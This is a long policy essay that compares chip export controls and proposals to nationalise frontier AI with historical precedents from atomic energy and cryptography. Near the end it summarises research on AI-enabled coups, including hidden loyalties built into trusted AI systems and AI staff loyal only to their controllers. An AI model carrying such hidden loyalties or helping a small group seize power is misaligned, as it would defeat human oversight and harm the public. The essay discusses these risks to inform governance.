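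The rule may also be open to challenge. BIS used to advise that selling computing power was a service outside its regulations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had asked Congress for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered rentals. This reading would make years of ordinary business in Southeast Asia illegal after the fact, and a company facing a penalty would have a good argument that nobody could have known the rule applied. The government has a stronger case with new shipments, since it can attach conditions to the export of the chips themselves.

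### Chip controls in the 2027 defence bill

Three bills would write tighter controls into law. The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. As introduced in the Senate, it would also require the Commerce Department to notify Congress 30 days before approving licences for advanced AI chips to adversaries, according to FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to have location tracking or a similar check on inventory. The MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines, would direct American officials to negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, and then to impose US controls on those allies' companies.

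The Senate's defence bill included all three chip provisions, while the House passed its version without comparable ones. By 4 December House and Senate leaders had approved adding the provisions to the final bill, and Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last sign-off needed. Eastland expected the text within days. Negotiators had changed little, but they had softened the MATCH Act. It would now require toolmakers such as the Dutch company ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than banning them from doing so.

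Both chambers still have to pass the bill and Trump has to sign it. That looks more likely than it did a year ago, when Nvidia and the White House got an earlier chip measure removed. The White House has since signalled support for some of the provisions, according to Mint, and *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that it added language on overseas data centres to the OVERWATCH Act. Nvidia had said chip tracking might not be feasible, but it has since announced that cloud companies outside the United States must use Nvidia's tracking software.

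European leaders have urged Washington to drop the measures on Dutch and Japanese companies. The State Department has meanwhile tried a more cooperative approach with Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to build supply chains for minerals, chips and data centres with friendly countries. One partner, Singapore, is also among the five countries that now need licences for advanced chips.

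### Whether chip controls buy time

Supporters of tighter controls argue that the controls delay rivals while a lead matters. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, told Congress that China was closing the gap through smuggling, remote access, distillation and its own chip production. The clearest evidence of a delay comes from Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the open-weight Kimi models, which expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance have also reportedly trained models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

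Moonshot's estimate is stronger evidence for controls than most statements by their supporters, because it comes from a company the controls affect. But the estimate is for a complete loss of access, and the November rule still allows licences and smaller rentals, so the actual delay will probably be shorter.

Opponents say export controls push China to do without American chips. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the controls to a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has also seen merit in keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips.

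The Huawei figures show that substitution is happening, but they are weak evidence that American controls caused it. Huawei grew while Washington was allowing H200 sales and Beijing was limiting purchases. A government that limits purchases of chips it is allowed to buy has already decided to replace them, and selling it more would probably not change that decision. The figures also count only the number of chips, not how much computing each one does.

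The satellite comparison is stronger as a warning about the MATCH Act. Foreign companies could build satellites without American parts, whereas making the most advanced chips requires machines from a handful of suppliers, including ASML. Controls on those machines could slow Huawei directly, which controls on Nvidia's chips cannot do. Controls on the machines also put much of the cost on allies. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, while Nvidia has already told investors to expect no revenue from there.

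## Precedents: atomic energy and cryptography

Chip controls depend on a physical bottleneck, because few companies can make advanced chips. After 1945 the US government used a similar bottleneck to make atomic energy a state monopoly, which Congress opened to private companies after eight years. From the 1970s the government also tried to restrain civilian research in cryptography, where there was nothing physical to control, but officials had given up most of their controls by 2000.

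### The Manhattan Project

Physicists began to keep atomic research secret before any government asked them to. German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, and within months many physicists saw that a bomb might be possible. In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee at Columbia University, tried to persuade colleagues in three countries to stop publishing fission research. He failed at first, but in June 1940 American scientists set up a committee to read papers on fission before journals printed them. Papers that were held back would eventually appear under their original dates, so their authors kept the credit.

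One withheld paper showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite incorrectly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the secrecy rules, suggests that the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result. This is good evidence that voluntary restraint can slow a rival, although it worked in a small field whose members mostly feared the same enemy.

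The Army took over the work in 1942, and its Corps of Engineers ran the Manhattan Project under General Leslie Groves, with industrial companies and universities as contractors. The project cost $2.2 billion, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, and its spending in the peak year equaled 0.4% of US GDP, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. Vannevar Bush, the scientist who got President Roosevelt's approval for the expanded effort, had guessed it would cost $400 million.

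The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project* that about 80% of the Manhattan Project's spending went on the plants that made enriched uranium and plutonium, and 4% on Los Alamos, the centre of the scientific work. A foreign government that stole the bomb's design would still have had to build such plants.

Groves allowed people to know only what they needed for their own task. He later said that if he had told the leading scientists everything, they would have turned to other interesting problems. Szilard told the Senate in December 1945 that this rule had delayed the bomb, because it kept Americans from realising in 1940 that they could produce enough of the right kind of uranium. British scientists, who shared information more freely, worked it out in 1941. The secrecy also prevented Congress from examining the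 budget, and Soviet spies still infiltrated the project.

### State ownership under the 1946 Act

Congress kept the monopoly after the war but gave it to civilians. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), with five members appointed by the president. The AEC owned all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, including any that a private researcher lawfully made, and had to compensate anyone who lost property this way. It also owned every plant that could make enough of either material for a bomb. Companies could run the plants under contract, and they needed a licence to buy or sell mined uranium ore.

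The US government had to take very little atomic technology from others, because its own Manhattan Project had built almost everything of value in the field. The government was also the only significant customer.

The Act also covered information. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power, unless the AEC had cleared the data for publication. Most official secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but restricted data is "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment it exists. A physicist with no government job could break the law by publishing a bomb design she had worked out herself, if she had reason to believe that it would help a foreign country. The maximum penalty for disclosure with intent to injure the United States was death.

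An early draft of the bill left basic science free and restricted only technical know-how. Congress dropped the distinction after witnesses said nobody could separate the two. One told senators that science and know-how ran into each other "in indescribable confusion".

Controls on nuclear material worked much better than controls on knowledge. No private group is known to have built a bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 also cut off most cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped start the Manhattan Project. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

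### Private reactors from 1954

Congress ended the monopoly on civilian uses in 1954, mainly because officials feared that other countries would get ahead. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) explains that the United States had no urgent need for nuclear electricity. But Britain was making progress, and one AEC commissioner warned in 1953 that countries short of energy would drift towards the Soviet Union if it won the "nuclear power race". American companies said they could not develop reactors without access to the data.

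The new law let private companies own reactors under a two-step licence. A company first needed a construction permit, for which the AEC had to find "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run safely. After building the plant, the company needed a second licence to load fuel and start up. Construction could therefore begin while engineers were still working on safety questions. By August 1955 five power companies or groups of companies had announced plans for reactors. The government owned the fuel until August 1964, when President Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called that rule "no longer appropriate" for a growing industry.

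Congress had told the AEC to make weapons, promote nuclear power and protect the public from it. Walker and Wellock conclude that these jobs "proved to be incompatible" in a single agency. In 1956, for example, the AEC approved an experimental reactor on Lake Erie despite the reservations of its own safety advisers. Its reputation as a regulator gradually suffered, and in 1974 Congress abolished the agency and gave responsibility for safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

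### The Progressive case

The 1954 law loosened the test for declassifying data but kept the rule that restricted data is born classified. For decades, enforcing the rule depended on publishers' cooperation. In 1950 the AEC objected to an article on the hydrogen bomb in Scientific American, and the magazine cut several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies.

In 1979 The Progressive, a political magazine in Wisconsin, refused to withhold an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on the basic design of a hydrogen bomb. Morland said he had worked out the design using only unclassified sources. The government sued, and in March Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish the technical parts.

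In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) accepted that the magazine's article probably wasn't a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb needs a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought it could save a medium-sized country some time, and that "time itself may be very important". He also reasoned that a later court could undo a wrong ruling against the magazine, while a wrong ruling against the government might contribute to a nuclear war.

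The order lasted about six months. Physicists at a government laboratory sent a senator a letter listing published sources for the secret. The Energy Department classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The magazine asked Warren to lift the order because the three central ideas were already public, according to a later opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin (1979). In September another Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, describing the design. The government gave up the next day, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. By then the case had cost the magazine $150,000.

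The government has never brought another such case against a publisher. The rule remains in force, and in 2001 the energy secretary used it to classify privately developed information on a laser method for separating isotopes.

### Secrecy orders and voluntary review in cryptography

After the Second World War the NSA employed most American experts on codes. It began to lose its lead over public researchers in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University described a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. A year later three researchers at MIT turned the idea into a practical system. The NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt ciphers it could not break.

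The NSA had few legal means of stopping cryptography research. In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that talks at its conferences might break arms export law. Researchers gave their talks anyway. In 1978 the Justice Department's lawyers advised the White House that using export law to restrain scientists' publications in the field would be unconstitutional.

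Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent commissioner can forbid an inventor to disclose an invention if a defence agency thinks publication would harm national security. The order applies even if the inventor received no government money. Inventors can claim compensation, but breaking the order can lead to two years in prison.

In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for a cipher device he had tried to patent. His university's chancellor protested in public, and newspapers covered the story. Officials withdrew the order in June, and the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, admitted that it had been a mistake. Officials also withdrew an order that a group of inventors in Seattle had received that spring for a cheap voice scrambler. The orders kept the two inventions secret for a few months and brought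 the NSA much unwelcome attention. Secrecy orders suit defence contractors, who expect to keep secrets, much better than professors, whose careers depend on publishing.

Inman then asked universities to cooperate. In February 1981, a study group of academics and an NSA lawyer recommended voluntary review. Researchers would send the NSA their cryptography papers before publication, and the agency could ask for changes, which the researchers were free to refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought the NSA had not shown that restraints were needed. The agency objected to few papers. It probably gained more from seeing new work early than from the changes it requested.

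A case in 1989 showed that a single outsider who disagreed could defeat voluntary review. Xerox submitted a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle that described two new ciphers. The NSA asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, found the request hard to refuse and agreed. One of the paper's reviewers gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. Voluntary review mattered less and less as the field grew and more of its members worked abroad.

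### The Clipper chip

By the 1990s officials worried more about encryption products than about research papers. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced Clipper, a chip for encrypting telephone calls. The government would keep a copy of every chip's key, split between two agencies, and police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves. The NSA designed the cipher and classified it. Other kinds of encryption stayed legal, but officials hoped federal purchases would make Clipper the standard.

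The chip sent a short block of data with each call so that police could find the right key. To stop users from removing the block, the receiving chip would not work unless the block passed a 16-bit check. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, pointed out that 16 bits allow only 65,536 possibilities. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average with his equipment. The call would then be strongly encrypted, and police could not use the block to find the right key.

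Stewart Baker, then the NSA's chief lawyer, defended Clipper by arguing that unbreakable encryption for everyone would also shield criminals and terrorists. That concern was reasonable, but a voluntary chip could do little about it, because careful criminals would buy something else, and honest customers could too. Foreign buyers had no reason to want an American chip whose keys the American government held, and anyone could get PGP, a free encryption program that Phil Zimmermann had released in 1991. In a 1994 poll for Time and CNN, 80% of Americans opposed Clipper. The government bought most of the Clipper phones. Officials had abandoned the chip by 1996, and they declassified its cipher in 1998.

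### Bernstein and the export rules

Export law held back strong encryption for longer. It treated encryption software as a weapon, so a company needed a licence to sell it abroad. From 1992 officials readily approved mass-market products with keys of up to 40 bits, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In August 1995 a student in France took eight days to decrypt a message from the export version of Netscape's browser by trying keys on borrowed computers. The American version used 128-bit keys, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys.

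The rules also led to odd distinctions. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a textbook by Bruce Schneier that included printed source code, but refused a licence for a disk containing the same code.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the department in 1992 whether he could publish a cipher he had written. It told him he needed a licence as an arms exporter. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that requiring a licence to publish it is censorship. A district judge agreed, and in May 1999 an appeals panel in San Francisco upheld her decision two to one. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for making a computer do something. The court then withdrew the decision to rehear the case with more judges, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. Bernstein therefore got most of what he wanted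 without setting a lasting precedent. In April 2000 another appeals court held, in a different case, that the First Amendment protects source code.

Under the rules of January 2000, companies could sell encryption of any strength to most countries after a single government review, and programmers could publish source code after notifying officials. The government relaxed its rules partly because of the court cases, but also because software companies were losing sales to foreign competitors and online shops and banks needed strong encryption.

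In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. Most of its members had received classified briefings, and they reported that the secret details were not essential to the policy debate.

The export rules probably helped the NSA for some years, since many foreign users had only weak encryption. They also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using weak 1990s-era encryption, because the software still supported the old export versions.

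### The NSA's elliptic-curve seeds

Until October 2026, people were suspicious of a set of elliptic curves that the NSA contributed to civilian cryptography and NIST adopted in 2000. Elliptic curves are mathematical objects that computers use to sign data and set up secure connections. Someone who chose a curve freely might choose one with a weakness that only they knew about. To prevent this, the designers ran a number called a seed through a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, and used the output to define the curve. This stopped anyone from starting with a weak curve and calculating a seed for it, but they could still try a great many seeds until one produced a weak curve, so it mattered where the seeds came from.

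The NSA supplied the seeds for NIST's elliptic curves without explanation, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, later recalled hashing a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but nobody could find the sentence, and he died in 2023. By then the NSA had put a backdoor into a different standard, a random-number generator called Dual_EC. Schneier's *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2023) included an account that blamed the agencies' ruined reputation for keeping conspiracy theories about the seeds alive. Other designers had already learned from the unexplained seeds. In 2005 the Brainpool group generated its curves from the digits of pi and e, which nobody could have chosen for a hidden purpose.

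Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the answer in less than half an hour. The model ignored the story about the joke and tested 34 combinations of random-number generators from the 1990s. Some of the seeds had a pattern of zeros typical of one common generator. The model reconstructed that generator's internal state and ran it backwards to its starting point, which was the time on the computer's clock. All ten starting times fell between May 1997 and April 1998.

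Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result and calculated how many seeds the NSA could have chosen from if it had cheated. Bernstein and a colleague had described an attack in which the NSA would have needed to search about 2^70 seeds. Bernstein had by then designed a competing curve. Even if the NSA could have picked any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 usable results from each, it would have had only about a billion (2^30) seeds, about a trillion times too few for that attack.

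A few details are still unexplained, including why about half of the seeds that met the known criteria never appeared in the standard. Valsorda allowed for this in the calculation.

The NSA's long silence did little harm to security, because most specialists trusted the curves all along. But it weakened public confidence in sound cryptography, which is partly why Valsorda had offered a reward for the answer. The NSA could have avoided the suspicion by publishing a few lines of code in 2000. Valsorda now recommends the NIST curves over Bernstein's, as engineers prepare to replace both with methods that resist quantum computers.

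### How frontier AI compares

| | Atomic energy in the 1940s | Cryptography, 1970s to 1990s | Frontier AI in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who leads the research | The government | The NSA at first, then universities and companies as well | A few private companies |
| Scarce physical input | Enriched uranium and plutonium | None | Advanced chips, mainly for training and large-scale use |
| How easily people can copy the product | The design easily, the bomb only with huge plants | Very easily | The weights easily, though running them takes hardware |
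| Civilian demand | Mostly a hope | Small at first, very large once people shopped and banked online | Very large |
| Whether outsiders can verify claims | Rarely | Yes, if the design is public | For models on sale, partly. For internal models and classified tests, no |

Frontier AI resembles atomic energy in its need for a scarce input, but it resembles cryptography in most other ways. The Manhattan Project spent most of its money on material that nobody could copy, whereas a developer's spending on training produces a file that a spy can steal. Controls on chips can therefore limit training roughly as controls on uranium limited bomb-making, but they do much less to stop a finished model from spreading.

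### Which lessons carry over

Analysts disagree about how useful the Manhattan Project is as a model. The Congressional Research Service, writing about energy policy in 2009, thought it could be a useful guide to funding. It found the comparison less useful for programmes that have several goals and depend on private customers, because the wartime government had one goal and was its own customer. Wellerstein goes further, arguing that only a threat on the scale of a Nazi atomic bomb could justify another such project, and that even then it would be a poor model of democratic government.

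Both objections apply to calls for a Manhattan Project for AI. In 1946 the state already owned the atomic industry, and in 1954 the mere prospect of civilian demand and foreign competition was enough to end its monopoly over civilian uses. A state monopoly on frontier AI would face both pressures from the start. The atomic case supports the more limited point that a government can build something very large very quickly if it has a clear goal and accepts the waste.

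The licensing system of 1954 is a closer precedent for regulating private developers. Its two steps could become one permit for training a large model and another for releasing it. This would fill a gap in EO 14409, since officials would learn about models that companies keep for internal use. But reactors took years to build and stayed in one place, while developers release new models every few months. An AI regulator would therefore have to decide much faster, with as little experience as the first reactor regulators had.

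The NSA has much the same conflict of interest as the AEC had, because it both uses frontier models and judges them. The AEC's wish to promote reactors influenced its decisions even though it had a safety staff and a panel of outside experts. This supports the proposal to have outside assessors check the NSA's benchmark.

Secrecy has a mixed record. The graphite paper shows that withholding a result can matter, and the export rules probably let the NSA read messages for some years longer. In the Davida, Progressive and Merkle cases, officials tried to suppress knowledge that people outside the government already had, and they failed within months. Secrecy works best when few people know something and all of them want to keep it quiet. Those conditions may hold for a while for a new training method inside one company, but not for an ability that several companies are about to sell.

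Judge Warren's argument about time is stronger for hacking than it was for the hydrogen bomb. An extra year before another country built the bomb gave nobody a way to protect their city from it, but a few months' delay in the spread of a hacking model gives software makers time to fix their products, provided they have the model themselves.

Voluntary access under EO 14409 has much in common with the NSA's review of cryptography papers, which began in 1981. It should be easier to run, because officials need the cooperation of a handful of companies instead of a whole academic field. The companies are also under more pressure to agree than most professors were, so Xerox is the better comparison.

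The courts would give the government less help than Warren did, because he relied on a statute that made atomic data secret from the moment it was created, and Congress has passed nothing similar for AI. A developer who wanted to publish weights could cite the rulings that source code is speech. The government could reply that weights are billions of numbers no human can read, which makes them more like a machine than an essay. The dissenting judge in Bernstein's case made a similar argument about source code, which people can read, so the argument would be stronger for weights.

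Clipper and the seeds both show why outsiders need something to check. Blaze found Clipper's flaw by experimenting with the hardware, even though the cipher was secret. The mystery of the seeds could be solved because NIST had published them. The classified benchmark under EO 14409 gives outsiders nothing similar to check. Officials could keep the questions secret and still publish a hash of the benchmark now. The hash would reveal nothing about the contents, but it would let a later inspector confirm that nobody had changed the test to suit a particular company.

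## Proposals for state direction or ownership of frontier AI

Some people want the US government to own frontier AI in the way that it owned almost everything of value in atomic energy in 1946. Many more propose less extensive intervention. The proposals differ on who would own a developer's assets and who would decide what it trains and releases. Ownership and control do not always go together. The government owns about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel but has no seat on its board. It owned no part of Anthropic in June 2026, when the Commerce Department decided who could use Claude Fable 5.

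| Form | What the state owns | Who decides what to train and release | Example or proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government-owned computing | Supercomputers and data centres | Developers, for their own models | The Genesis Mission |
| Public shareholding | Part of a company | The company's managers, unless the public shares carry enough votes | The 2025 stake in Intel |
| Supervised consortium | Possibly a share in a joint venture | Companies and officials together | A merger of leading developers' research under Pentagon contracts |
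| Soft nationalisation | Nothing | The company, except where the state insists on approval | The order against Fable 5 |
| State-run project | The computers and the weights | Officials | National laboratories made out of failed AI companies |

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is meant to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). The Energy Department runs it through its 17 national laboratories. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) reported that Oak Ridge National Laboratory was contributing two new computing systems, Discovery and Lux, and that the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons would work on classified AI.

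The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is to give scientists a single online platform where they sign in once, choose a frontier model and combine it with simulation tools and the laboratories' data. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that the department showed the platform in July 2026, after several delays, in a recorded video that slightly disappointed some of the audience. By October the department had chosen 297 research projects, according to its announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Several agencies are contributing to the mission, which is valued at $5 billion in Washenko's *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (2026). Darío Gil, the under secretary in charge, disputes reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it.

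So far Genesis is mostly a way for the state to use frontier AI. The partners include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and the speed Gil promises depends on access to big technology companies' supercomputers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). Officials can run a model on public computers, beyond its developer's control, but the government still needs a developer to supply it.

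### Shares in AI companies

The government bought 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion in August 2025. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that the stake was worth as much as $61 billion at its peak and about $41 billion in October 2026. It counts 43 federal deals of this kind since Trump returned to office. The Intel stake has been a very good investment, but it is poor evidence that a shareholding lets officials direct a company, because it came without a board seat.

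Two proposals would extend the idea to AI developers, but they would give the public very different degrees of control. Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested that six companies each give the government 5% of their shares. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, put the total value at about $800 billion, most of which would come from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Stakes of 5% in Anthropic and OpenAI would together be worth about $118 billion, based on Anthropic's $965 billion valuation and the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI is reportedly seeking.

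Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies' stock, paid in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, with voting rights and board seats (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). With half the votes, the fund could block most major decisions. Altman's plan, by contrast, would mainly give the public money.

Trump called a public stake "a beautiful thing" in June. A source said in July that Anthropic had held no talks about such a stake. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Trump answered "I might" when asked about investing in the two companies in an autumn interview with TIME.

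Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that a small, non-voting government stake could help companies that the public distrusts, because citizens would share in the profits. Such a stake could also leave taxpayers with losses. OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026, and Lichtenberg compares buying into loss-making AI companies to a bailout.

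The main effect on national security would be a conflict of interest. A government that owned shares in OpenAI would profit from its sales, which would give it a reason to approve the company's models quickly and to be harder on competitors it does not own. Ownership would add little protection, since a shareholder cannot stop a foreign spy from stealing the weights.

### Consortia and soft nationalisation

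Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known proposal for a consortium in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the leading American developers to merge their work more or less voluntarily and form a joint venture with cloud companies and the government. The Pentagon would deal with the venture much as it deals with Boeing. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site under strict vetting and monitoring. After the most dangerous period, the companies could return to civilian products.

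The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress, and the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. The commission wanted to fund the programme through multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted a "DX" rating for AI equipment, the highest priority under the rules that let the government compel supply. The companies would stay private, whereas the government owned the main plants of the wartime Manhattan Project.

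Under soft nationalisation, the state leaves ownership alone and takes control of the decisions it cares about. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from June 2026, describes three stages:

- visibility, through tests, reports and security requirements
- conditional permission, through limits on who may use a model or on releasing its weights
- operational integration, through classified versions, secure facilities and computing that the government directs

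By December 2026 the United States had put parts of all three into practice, through voluntary testing, the June order against Anthropic and the agreements to run models on classified networks.

The Cairo Review concludes that soft nationalisation is already under way, and Kalash goes further, counting subsidies, export controls and dependence on government contracts as forms of nationalisation. That definition is too broad, since it would mean that most countries nationalised banking and medicine long ago. A more useful test is whether a developer can refuse. By that test, the June order counts as nationalisation, because Anthropic could not refuse it without going to court. Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon do not, because it turned down the terms and kept control of the company, despite serious consequences.

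One writer of the essay *Soft nationalization* commented that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control, such as over hacking tools, weapons and China's access to technology, and relatively little over commercial uses. That describes most American policy in 2026, but the Fable 5 order was much broader and covered every use of the model.

### The argument for a state-run project

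People call for full nationalisation for different reasons. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail financially. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), Ackerman argues for nationalisation because he considers AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold.

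The national security argument assumes that frontier AI will decide the balance of power, that private companies cannot protect it and should not command it, and that a state could run the work well. Aschenbrenner relied on all three assumptions to predict and defend his consortium, and the case for a fully state-run project would depend on them even more.

### Whether a lead would decide the balance of power

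Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of a few months could be decisive in a war between states with AI much smarter than people. He argued that such AI could design new weapons so quickly that the whole American arsenal would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s.

A technology's military importance does not by itself require the state to own it. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* points out that tanks and missiles depend on electricity, steel and computing, which governments mostly buy from private companies. Aschenbrenner could answer that slightly better steel never let one country disarm another. His argument therefore depends on short leads being decisive, and the events of 2026 are only weak evidence on that question. In April, Anthropic had the strongest known hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview, and used its lead to help defenders, but the model was far from the kind of system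 Aschenbrenner described.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) accepts that such AI could give one state power over all others and concludes that a state project would therefore be dangerous. It argues that if China believed an American project would soon give Washington that power, or that Washington would lose control of its AI, waiting would be riskier than sabotage. China could start by spying, then pay or blackmail insiders to damage the training run. If that failed, it could hack the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. The paper calls the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

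They also think the project would be hard to protect. A desert compound would be visible from satellites, and a large fraction of the project's top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. Building the data centre underground could take three to five times as long and push the cost to several hundred billion dollars.

However, much of this applies to private developers too. If a private American company were about to build a decisive weapon, China would have the same reason to sabotage it. A missile strike on American soil would also risk nuclear war, so covert sabotage is the more credible threat, though the attacker could never be sure it had worked. Aschenbrenner wanted to reduce the incentive for sabotage by offering other countries the civilian benefits and promising not to use the technology offensively against them. Other countries would find this offer hard to trust, because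 the United States would soon be strong enough to go back on it.

State ownership would increase the risk of sabotage by other countries because it would concentrate the work in one place and signal a national purpose. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that other countries could see a national project as an attempt to build extremely threatening weapons. A government that wants a lead without provoking sabotage has a good reason to leave the work spread across several companies and avoid the words "Manhattan Project".

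### Whether companies should hold the technology

The claim that companies cannot protect their models alone has better evidence, since most companies probably could not keep out a leading intelligence service. Aschenbrenner considered this almost enough on its own to justify a government project, because only a state can vet staff against intelligence files or defend a data centre from attack.

Companies can get much of that help without changing owners, and NSPM-11 already offers it to willing companies. The state's own security record is not reassuring either. Soviet spies penetrated the wartime atomic bomb project, and China is suspected of breaching a CIA system.

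The claim that executives should not command such a powerful technology is harder to answer. Aschenbrenner compared their control of it to letting a chief executive control nuclear weapons. He wrote that elected governments at least have courts, legislatures and generals who refuse illegal orders, whereas AI companies' special governance arrangements collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

But moving control to the state could put it in even fewer hands. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, examine how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. Forethought, the organisation that published their report, lists heads of state and military officials among the most likely plotters, along with the leaders of AI projects. There are three dangers:

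- AI systems that replace human staff could be loyal only to the people in charge.
- Someone could build hidden loyalties into a system that everyone else trusts.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the best tools for hacking, planning and designing weapons.

The first danger weakens Aschenbrenner's reply. Generals can block an illegal order by refusing it only if the person giving it needs them. Aschenbrenner noted that a chief executive could attempt a coup without any employees, because AI would have replaced most of them. The same is true of a president whose AI systems have replaced soldiers and analysts. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers and that projects share their models with multiple stakeholders. A single state project would make it difficult to buy from several suppliers.

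*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether centralisation is wise but sets out checks to make it safer. It proposes that Congress create a board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or stop the training of new models. Staff could call an emergency halt or dissent anonymously, and a separate team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint. Aschenbrenner suggested another check, Senate confirmation of key officials.

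These safeguards would work only if a president accepted them when they were inconvenient. In August a federal judge found that the administration had punished Anthropic for its public statements. The ruling gives some reason to doubt that the same officials would accept a board's refusal. It also shows that a private company can at least sue.

### Whether a state could run it well

Aschenbrenner was least confident about this premise. He was not sure a government project would be competent, but he thought leaving the job to start-ups was closer to "praying for the best". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects central control to slow innovation and lead to cronyism.

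A state project would need researchers who already work for companies. It could lose some, particularly foreign citizens, to security vetting and others to restrictions on where they could work and live. The Cairo Review similarly argues that Beijing could easily seize a developer but might then lose the people who made it valuable. A consortium would reduce this risk because researchers could keep their employers and salaries, but they would still have to accept the vetting.

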